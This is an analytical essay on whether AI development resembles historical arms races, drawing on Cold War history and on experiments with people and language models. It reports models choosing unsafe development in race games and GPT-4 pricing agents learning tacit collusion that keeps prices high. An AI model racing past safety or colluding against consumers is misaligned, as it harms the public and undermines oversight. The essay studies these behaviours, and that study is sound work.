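Most of the spending that makes AI look like a race is private. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to a 2026 article in Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reports plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These plans add up to as much as $740 billion, or 80 per cent more than in 2025. Some of this money has nothing to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Even so, the total is more than twelve times the Pentagon's request for AI and command and control. Scharre's figure for AI is one per cent of the defence budget, which for the previous year would be about $10 billion, or a fortieth of what the four companies invested in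 2025.

If this money counted, American spending would easily pass Wallace's growth test. Scharre replies that adding it would make the word "arms" even less apt, because most private investment in AI is not in weapons. He is right about the definition, which concerns the military spending of nations, while this money comes from four American companies competing largely with one another. The Pentagon's purchases from them are already in its budget, so adding their data centres would count some of the same capacity twice. The military share of the companies' spending is also probably small. Three of them earned less than 1% of their revenue from defence and intelligence awards from 2018 to 2022, and the same share of the $740 billion would be less than $7.4 billion.

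Even if commercial AI investment is not part of an arms race, a rival government may still respond to it. Unlike a shipping company's freighters, which make poor warships, a data centre that serves office workers this month can run intelligence software the next. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so Chinese planners who watch American data centres multiply can't easily tell how much of that capacity the Pentagon could use. If they assumed the worst and raised their own military spending, and Washington did the same in response, commercial investment would have started an arms race.

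## What drove earlier arms races and what restrained them

A government may arm because a rival has armed, because it wrongly believes that a rival is arming, or because people at home want the weapons. Scholars have spent a century trying to tell these causes apart in earlier arms races. On a few occasions, enemies have held back without a treaty to compel them, and those cases suggest what makes tacit restraint last.

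### Richardson's equations

The standard model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began work on it while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. As Smith explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), it consists of two equations, in which *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

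d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which that country's arms grow. The first country adds arms in proportion to its rival's, at rate *k*. Its own arms slow this growth at rate *a*, which Richardson called fatigue. The constant *g* is its grievance, a push to arm that does not depend on the rival's arms. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for the second country.

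Suppose that *x* and *y* measure the two countries' yearly military spending, and that both countries have a reaction of 0.5, a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 10. When they spend equally and their spending is constant, 0.5*x* − *x* + 10 = 0, so each spends 20. If they did not react to each other, each would settle at 10. The rivalry doubles spending in this example, but spending still levels off.

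If fatigue falls to 0.4, each country's spending grows by 0.1*x* + 10 a year, so growth speeds up as *x* rises. Starting from 20, spending reaches about 226 after ten years and 787 after twenty. In general, spending levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning fatigue outweighs reaction, and grows without limit if *ab* is smaller.

A third country can destabilize an arms race that would level off between two. With a reaction of 0.6 and a fatigue of 1, two countries' arms levels settle at 25 each. If a third country joins with the same numbers, each country reacts to two rivals. Its combined reaction is then 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so all three countries' arms levels grow without limit.

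Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The countries in his model respond to the arms a rival already has without predicting what it will do next, so they are not tacitly coordinating.

### What the statistical tests found

Richardson compared his model with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in that spending as support. But Smith points out that processes inside each country, or both countries responding to a third, could produce the same growth. In the example above, spending grew by 0.1*x* + 10 a year because each country reacted to the other. Spending figures alone could not show that this was the cause, because spending would follow exactly the same path in a country that ignored its rival but whose arms industry used each contract to win more, so that fatigue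 was −0.1 and reaction was zero.

Later studies tested whether one country's spending helps predict the other's. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries or alliances that scholars commonly describe as being in arms races, and found that in most pairs each side's spending was independent of the other's. Smith reports that most surveys of such work find only limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan were a partial exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became openly nuclear powers.

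These results are evidence against the idea that rivals' military budgets respond to each other in a simple, steady way, but they are weaker evidence that rivals ignore each other. The results depend on how researchers measure arms, which exchange rate and time lag they use, and which other influences they include. A test can fail because the theory is wrong or because one of these choices was. Researchers can also keep changing their choices until the data agree with what they already believed.

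### The Anglo-German naval race

In the Anglo-German naval race, Germany's Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who was behind both laws, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. Since 1889 Britain had aimed for a navy as large as the next two largest combined, which Smith cites as a real example of a reaction rule. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, whose ten heavy guns and turbine engines made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany began building its first ships of this kind in 1907, and a 1908 law raised its pace to four large warships a year.

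Britain then built faster because of a mistaken forecast. In March 1909 ministers told Parliament that Germany seemed to be secretly building ahead of schedule and might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, spoke of 21 or more. The Admiralty wanted six new ships, and ministers trying to save money wanted four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", Britain ordered eight. Germany had placed some orders early, but in March 1912 it had only nine dreadnoughts in service, including battlecruisers.

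Domestic interests also contributed to the naval race between Britain and Germany. H. H. Mulliner, who ran a Coventry arms company that was short of naval orders, had been warning the Admiralty since 1906 that the German gunmaker Krupp was expanding its works. In Germany, Tirpitz had the number of ships and their replacement dates set by law so that parliament could not trim the fleet each year. For much of the race, German shipyards therefore followed a legal timetable rather than responding to each British budget.

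Britain's reactions to German shipbuilding before the First World War are easier to document than reactions in most arms races, because British leaders announced them. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, said that Britain would keep a lead of 60 per cent in dreadnoughts over Germany's existing programme and build two ships for every one that Germany added. He also proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start a new battleship. Germany did not accept.

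### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. A history by the CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to an intelligence estimate, drafted soon afterwards, that the Soviet programme might already be on a "crash" basis. American officials came to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

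The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* reproduces the conclusions of a later forecast, the 1959 estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Air Force intelligence dissented from parts of the estimate and gave much higher figures for later years. The table compares both forecasts with what American intelligence concluded once it had better evidence, mostly from spy satellites.

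| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (September 1961) |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 105–120 (October 1963) |

According to the September 1961 estimate printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the first Soviet ICBM worked but was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. They had meanwhile deployed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe, so most of the Soviet build-up could not reach the United States.

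Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, attribute the mistaken belief in a missile gap to Soviet secrecy and boasting, scarce intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests. The Air Force, which stood to receive many of the weapons that a gap would justify, was the slowest to revise its view. In September 1961 it still thought the Soviet Union had about 50 ICBM launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense that year, says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he thought the Air Force had misread the evidence without meaning to mislead anyone. An organisation's interests can affect how it reads ambiguous evidence even if everyone in it is honest.

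According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. A statistical test comparing American missiles with actual Soviet ones could miss this reaction, because the Americans were responding to missiles that existed only in forecasts.

The build-up continued after satellites had corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap. In December 1962, more than a year after that correction, McNamara advised President Kennedy to work out what the strategic forces required and then "take that requirement and double it and buy it" (quoted in Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014). By the time of McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara said in the speech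 that planners had to assume the "worst plausible case". A government that follows this rule prepares for the worst its rival might plausibly do, so better information slows its build-up only if it rules out the worst cases.

American forecasters later made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet buildup. According to Time's *The ABM*, the United States concluded in 1965 that the Soviet Union had stopped competing in numbers, but the Soviets later surged ahead. In *Production and Deployment of the Nike-X*, a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara reported that the Soviets were deploying protected ICBMs faster than estimated the previous year.

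### Why missiles acquired many warheads

In a September 1967 speech, McNamara gave the best-known statement of the view that each superpower was driving the other to arm. He said that a build-up by either side, whatever its intentions, would trigger a reaction from the other, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race. If the United States built a heavy missile defence, he argued, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it out. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* contains excerpts from the speech.

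MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets, seemed to fit this account. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the United States could overwhelm it by putting more warheads on each missile. Once the Americans had MIRVs, the Soviets would want them too. But the American move rested partly on an assumption that the Soviets would extend the Moscow system across the whole country, which McNamara, in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, later called reasonable "but perhaps incorrect".

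The timing and design of MIRVs raise doubts about this explanation. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes a 1973 book by Ronald Tammen that dates the idea of putting MIRVs on Minuteman missiles to 1962–3, when the purpose was to cover more targets cheaply. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter told senators in 1969 that several unguided warheads were enough to get past a missile defence, and that aiming each one separately was useful for hitting scattered targets. The 1972 treaty that strictly limited both countries' missile defences was a sharper test of the explanation. James Schlesinger, a later secretary of defense, testified in 1974 that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviets had no missile defence. But it kept deploying them, and he defended further research as insurance in case the Soviets broke the treaty.

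The political scientist James Kurth looked for domestic causes. In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972), he used the term "follow-on imperative" for the pressure on a government to give a big contractor a new order, usually for a similar weapon, as its old one runs out. A "bail-out imperative" is the similar pressure to give orders to contractors in financial trouble. Boeing made the Minuteman missile and then its MIRVed successor, and Lockheed made the submarine missile Polaris and then the MIRVed Poseidon, which fits the follow-on imperative. But single-warhead missiles could also have kept the production lines busy, so the imperative doesn't explain why the new missiles carried multiple warheads. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (1984), Kurth found that his imperatives explained many American weapons decisions but did not easily fit MIRVs, for which strategic and bureaucratic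 explanations seemed more plausible.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon also rejects vested interests as the main cause. He thinks the United States wanted to be able to destroy Soviet weapons before launch and to offset a Soviet programme producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year. If he is right, the Americans were reacting more to Soviet missiles than to Soviet defences. Domestic politics still limited the choices. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, wrote that MIRVs were the only feasible response because many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending.

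The arms talks of the time produced something close to tacit coordination to keep racing. The United States, which had finished testing its MIRVs, offered to ban deploying them but not making them. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested its own, offered to ban making and deploying them but not testing them. Each proposal would have done little to restrict the side that made it, and neither side accepted the other's. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that cynics might suspect "sub rosa cooperation" between two parties that wanted to keep MIRVs but appear not to. If the cynics were right, each government preferred a joint build-up to joint restraint, and neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the trust dilemma describes their position.

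The Soviets did follow, and eventually had 5,630 warheads on about 1,400 land-based missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*. CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs* calls for putting several warheads back on American missiles now that the last treaty limiting them has expired and the United States has two major nuclear rivals instead of one.

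What restraint could have achieved in the Cold War also depends on whether each side was building up in reaction to the other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) complains that opponents of American weapons programmes have used this action-reaction story since the early 1960s to argue that other countries would stop if the United States did. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, thought that the Soviets built up whether the Americans did or not. If so, American restraint alone would have gained little. But missile programmes take years, so a Soviet build-up that continued through an American pause could also have been a delayed reaction to earlier American deployments.

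### Truces in the trenches

Opposing infantry on the Western Front in the First World War often stopped trying to kill each other. In *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), the sociologist Tony Ashworth estimated that these truces occurred in about a third of British units' tours in the trenches. The two sides left each other alone at mealtimes, and gunners shelled the same spots at the same times each day so that the enemy could keep away. Soldiers also showed they could do harm if they chose. Snipers would hit the same point on a wall until they made a hole in it, and a unit that took casualties during a truce might fire back two or three shots for every one.

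In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained the trench truces of World War I as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same small units faced each other for weeks, so each could respond in kind to restraint or attack. The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that a soldier who fired exposed himself to danger and gained little, so he might have preferred peace whatever the enemy did. If Gelman is right, we can learn less from the truces about overcoming the temptation to attack than Axelrod thought.

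Some truces in the trenches of the First World War came close to being agreements. Axelrod retells an incident in which German shells landed during a quiet spell and a German soldier called out an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Gilbert treats such excuses as one sign that people have a joint commitment and are not merely matching each other's behavior.

The generals ended many of the truces by ordering raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could miss on purpose without their superiors noticing, but headquarters could check whether a raid had brought back prisoners. Each raid also gave the other side something to avenge.

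### Gas in the Second World War

The main armies in Europe entered the Second World War with stocks of poison gas, and none used it on a large scale on the battlefield. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, but it allowed countries to make and store them and had no means of enforcement. Several countries had reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the United States had not ratified the protocol. Leaders also relied on threats. In 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities.

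A mistaken belief helped keep Germany from using gas in the Second World War. Germany had developed nerve agents far deadlier than any Allied gas, but in 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too, when in fact the Allies had none. Gas was also a poor weapon for fast-moving armies, and many officers disliked it, so fear of retaliation was not the only reason for restraint.

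States still used gas against people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China, and Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with it in its death camps. This contrast is the best evidence that the threat of retaliation mattered, since the treaty and the distaste for gas did not protect these victims.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain kept testing but offered to stop for a year once negotiations on a test ban began at the end of October. The Soviets resumed testing in the autumn, and after two more Soviet tests in early November all three countries stopped. They had signed no agreement, but their coordination was more than tacit because each had publicly said what it would do if the others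 did the same.

Large atmospheric tests were easy to detect, but small underground ones were not, and the negotiators spent much of their time on how to check for them. The limit on testing was also slightly unclear. American scientists secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the government did not count as weapons tests.

At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It had prepared during the talks, and its autumn series included the largest man-made explosion in history, about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed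 a treaty banning all but underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

### What carries over to AI

In all three cases, each side knew what counted as a breach, could see the breaches that mattered most, and could retaliate. AI developers can retaliate too, since a company or government that sees a rival speed up can also speed up. But no single shell could win the war in the trenches, and armies with gas masks and stockpiles could survive a first gas attack and respond. If a short lead in AI became permanent, speeding up in response would come too late. If Scharre is right that armed forces adopt AI years behind the frontier, military rivals should usually have time to respond.

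Breaches are harder to see in AI development than in nuclear testing. Outsiders can see a new model when a company releases it, but not while it is in training. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing. In 1961 observers could detect a Soviet nuclear test within hours, but the Soviet Union had prepared for its tests in secret during the test-ban talks. Secret training would give an AI developer the same kind of head start, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that race unobserved.

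Clear limits may be the hardest feature of earlier restraint to reproduce with AI. Soldiers could tell whether gas had been used, but AI capabilities improve by degrees, and developers trying to go slower have no obvious pace to settle on. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would set a definite limit, but better methods would let developers build more capable models within it. Limits on particular uses are clearer. For example, two armed forces could each refuse to let AI order a nuclear launch, though neither could easily inspect the other's software.

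The truces and the non-use of gas also restrained only the use of weapons that both sides already had. Armies kept making shells and gas throughout. An AI race is mostly about development, and attempts to restrain development have a worse record. Germany did not accept Churchill's proposed naval holiday, and the superpowers did not ban MIRVs. The 34-month test moratorium comes closest to a pause in development, because weapons designers depended on tests.

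## What people and AI models do in race experiments

Nobody has measured the payoffs in the real AI race, and past arms races had several causes at once. In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs and can change one thing at a time. If players race because of the payoffs, they should slow down when the payoffs no longer favor racing. If they race because of what they expect from a rival, they should respond to what the rival does. And if the description of the game matters, they may play differently when only the description changes.

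### Two people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of strangers play rival technology companies online. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more each round. Against a safe rival, it paid 2.4 units and safe development paid 1. Against an unsafe rival, it paid 2 units and safe development paid 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

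Only winners, including tied ones, risked a setback. A winner's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything they had earned in the race.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. The table shows their behaviour alongside the expected earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round, calculated with the paper's formulas.

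| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At 10 per cent, playing unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 per cent, the payoffs form a trust dilemma, in which a player should play safe only if they are at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will too. At 90 per cent, they need to be only 3 per cent sure. Yet people played unsafe just as often at 90 per cent as at 60 per cent.

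Real players could also vary their choices, and a single unsafe move is enough to edge ahead of a rival who never makes one, so some unsafe play makes sense even at high risk. But when Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the rival's last move, the only equilibrium at 90 per cent risk was still to start safe and then copy, which means both players play safe throughout.

The higher rate at 10 per cent is also weak evidence that payoffs mattered. The researchers added that group later, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics.

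People seemed to respond to each other. A player who had just played safe had 90 per cent higher odds of switching to unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe. In another analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play, the increase was only 33 per cent and could plausibly be due to chance. But that analysis may understate the reaction, because the experimenters paired people at random, so a pair's general level could result from the players reacting to each other.

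The claim in the paper's title about falling behind has less support. Players who were behind took more risks mainly when both players had just played safe, and that link was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers found all these patterns in exploratory work after their two planned predictions had failed. They had expected less unsafe play at 90 per cent than at 60, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices.

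The experiment therefore somewhat supports the idea that racers react to rivals, but it cannot show that they coordinate tacitly. Players did not say before each move what they expected the rival to do, and someone who copies a rival may be retaliating or trying to keep up. The stakes were also tiny, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster caused by one AI developer could hurt everyone. Each player also decided alone and did not have to satisfy investors or generals.

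### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote, tested seven language models in the same game, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

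Each model was also far more uniform than the human group. A sorting algorithm found eleven common patterns in the sequences of moves. All eleven occurred among the people, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers compared 340 different people with repeated runs of the same model.

Some models followed the payoffs more closely than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash played unsafe 100 per cent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 per cent at the highest. GPT-5-nano, however, played unsafe only 12 to 15 per cent of the time at all three risk levels, even where caution cost it money.

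The wording of a model's instructions could matter more than any of this. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models received an instruction and the people did not. Still, the result means that a developer could make an AI agent race or hold back by changing a few words, without changing the payoffs.

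The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two small OpenAI models.

| Players in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither AI model raced steadily more as rivals joined, unlike the labs in Gan's model. This is weak evidence about how the number of rivals affects racing, because each extra player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of AI model, risk level and group size.

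It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a comprehension test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A model with the same weakness could produce a plausible series of moves without following a strategy.

### The same payoffs with and without a story

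*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about dangerous uses of AI. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

Other scenarios are trust dilemmas or games of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both get their worst outcome if neither does. The table shows how often two copies of a model reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

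| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as game theory would suggest for a selfish player that trusts its partner. It usually refused to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but usually cooperated in the trust dilemma. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where it had a selfish reason not to, than in the trust dilemma. The two games had different stories as well as different payoffs, so the payoffs may not explain why each model's behavior differed between them.

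Cobben and colleagues tested the effect of the story more directly by showing models only the payoffs from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas. The models then defected about 91 per cent of the time, whereas pairs had cooperated in 47 per cent of cases when given the story. The stories mention dangers to the public that do not appear in the two players' payoffs, so a model that cooperated may have been taking other people into account rather than misreading the game. Leaders who see the AI race only as a contest between two sides could likewise miss a reason for restraint that they would otherwise accept.

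The researchers also tried adding a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side, much as in Schelling's experiment with the lost $16. Across six models and all the games, this raised the rate of the best joint outcome from 62 to 93 per cent. Models are trained to follow instructions, so they may have treated the recommendation as an instruction. Promises could backfire in chicken, where models told that the other side would give way often pressed on. The share of games in which both sides pressed on rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

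### Role-played races

Wargames resemble real organisations more closely. In Intelligence Rising, teams of usually two or three people play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. They choose policies, divide up research effort and can keep some actions secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that recurred across 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

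When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. Blocs usually formed along national lines, and the players representing China and its technology company tended to sit together and plan as one team without being told to. American companies often resisted working on autonomous weapons, but in quite a few games they agreed to in return for resources or favourable policy. In a few games the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, but someone often broke the agreement. In almost every game the facilitator offered the team about to deploy such a system the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

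The bargains over weapons resemble the shared interest between companies and armed forces described earlier, but the players made them by talking, so they are explicit agreements rather than tacit coordination. They also show how a company and a government can end up helping each other even if they start with different goals.

The races themselves are weaker evidence, because the rules encouraged them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many actions on the spot and then wrote the paper. They filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to, and may have acted out a scenario they already knew. Teams that refused to wait at the end of an afternoon's game also faced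 no real consequences.

### Sellers that learn not to compete

The clearest experimental case of coordination without communication comes from pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated a market where sellers set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and tracks which ones are profitable. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude.

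High prices alone do not prove that sellers are colluding. A pricing program might never have learned that a lower price would earn more. A colluding seller knows that a price cut would earn it more today but expects its rival to punish the cut.

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at the competitive price and 15 at a higher one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 20 for a week, which is worth it if the rival never responds. If the rival responds with three weeks at the competitive price, the seller gains 5 once and then loses 5 in each of those weeks, so it does better to keep its price high. The threat works only if the sellers return to high prices afterwards, because otherwise the seller that punishes would also lose for good. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) explains that the Q-learning programs behaved in a similar way,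 punishing price cuts for several periods, less severely each time.

Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, so some economists doubted that such collusion would occur in real markets. Fish and colleagues therefore tested language models, which need no special training. In each of 42 runs, two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. After each period, each agent received both prices and its own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither was told that its rival was a program.

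Prices settled above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. When they pointed out that undercutting a rival usually sells more, prices were lower than with the first version. Agents given the first version also answered correctly when asked about the effect of undercutting. The main finding held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2.

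An agent typically lowered its price after its rival did, and the effect faded over several periods. That fits the punishment pattern, but an ordinary competitor would also follow a rival's price down. The plans each agent wrote for itself provide better evidence. Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and restarted the market. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars can't fully explain the pricing in the original runs, because only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in those plans mentioned price wars.

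Language models can also limit competition by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), they did this while running firms that chose how much of several products to make.

An agent that keeps its price high because it expects its rival to do the same, and to retaliate if undercut, is coordinating tacitly in the loose sense, however the law classifies it. The agents in these experiments coordinated to avoid a price war, which is the counterpart of an AI race in these markets. The experiments therefore suggest that rivals could learn to slow down together, not that AI developers have learned to race together. Even slowing down together would require rivals to interact often enough and to see and answer each other's moves quickly. The pricing agents saw every price immediately and had 300 periods to recover from a mistake, while an AI developer may learn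 of a rival's progress only months later and may not get a second chance.

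## Whether AI companies follow one another in speeding up and slowing down

AI companies cannot watch one another as closely as the pricing agents did, but they still appear to move together. They release new models within weeks of one another, and in September 2026 the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace on the same day. Some of this happens because the companies react to one another, and some would have happened even if each had ignored the rest.

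### Telling reaction from coincidence

Companies may speed up together because they share chips, ideas and investors, and their launch dates also coincide by chance. If four companies each launch something every 60 days on unrelated schedules, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them will launch something in the week after a fifth company launches a model. A launch that comes a few days after a rival's is therefore weak evidence of a reaction. Training a model takes months, so within a few days a company can at most bring forward a model it has nearly finished.

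Events that affect only one company are more informative, provided its competitors know about them. A record of what a company had planned before its rival changed pace is even more informative, because outsiders can see whether the plan changed.

Delays can also share a cause. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take its best models off the market, for twenty days according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI then put off the full release of GPT-5.6. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials forced both delays, because they thought GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. The dates alone therefore don't show that OpenAI slowed down to match its rival.

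### Launches brought forward

TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had reached OpenAI, whose leaders then decided to release ChatGPT within weeks. If both accounts are right, OpenAI hurried because it expected Anthropic to launch a chatbot and did not know that Anthropic had decided against it.

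In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman announced a change of plan more openly, writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched a new model, o3-mini, four days later, but he had said before R1's release that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so its launch does not show that OpenAI moved any releases up.

In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 did well, Altman declared a "code red" and delayed work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. The code red is good evidence that OpenAI reassigned staff in response to a rival, but because an executive said the model had been in preparation for months, it is weaker evidence that OpenAI built the model faster.

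Testing times have also shrunk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, which could shorten a test without weakening it. But automation does not explain the Washington Post's account of GPT-4o in 2024, in which staff squeezed safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date that managers had already set. That was one day before Google's annual developer conference, which Google had announced months earlier. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

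### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Frontier AI companies publish frameworks that set out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google in May 2024. The companies may have been imitating one another, responding to governments, or both. Anthropic has long claimed that its good practices spread by imitation. The British government had also asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and Google published its framework days before the next summit.

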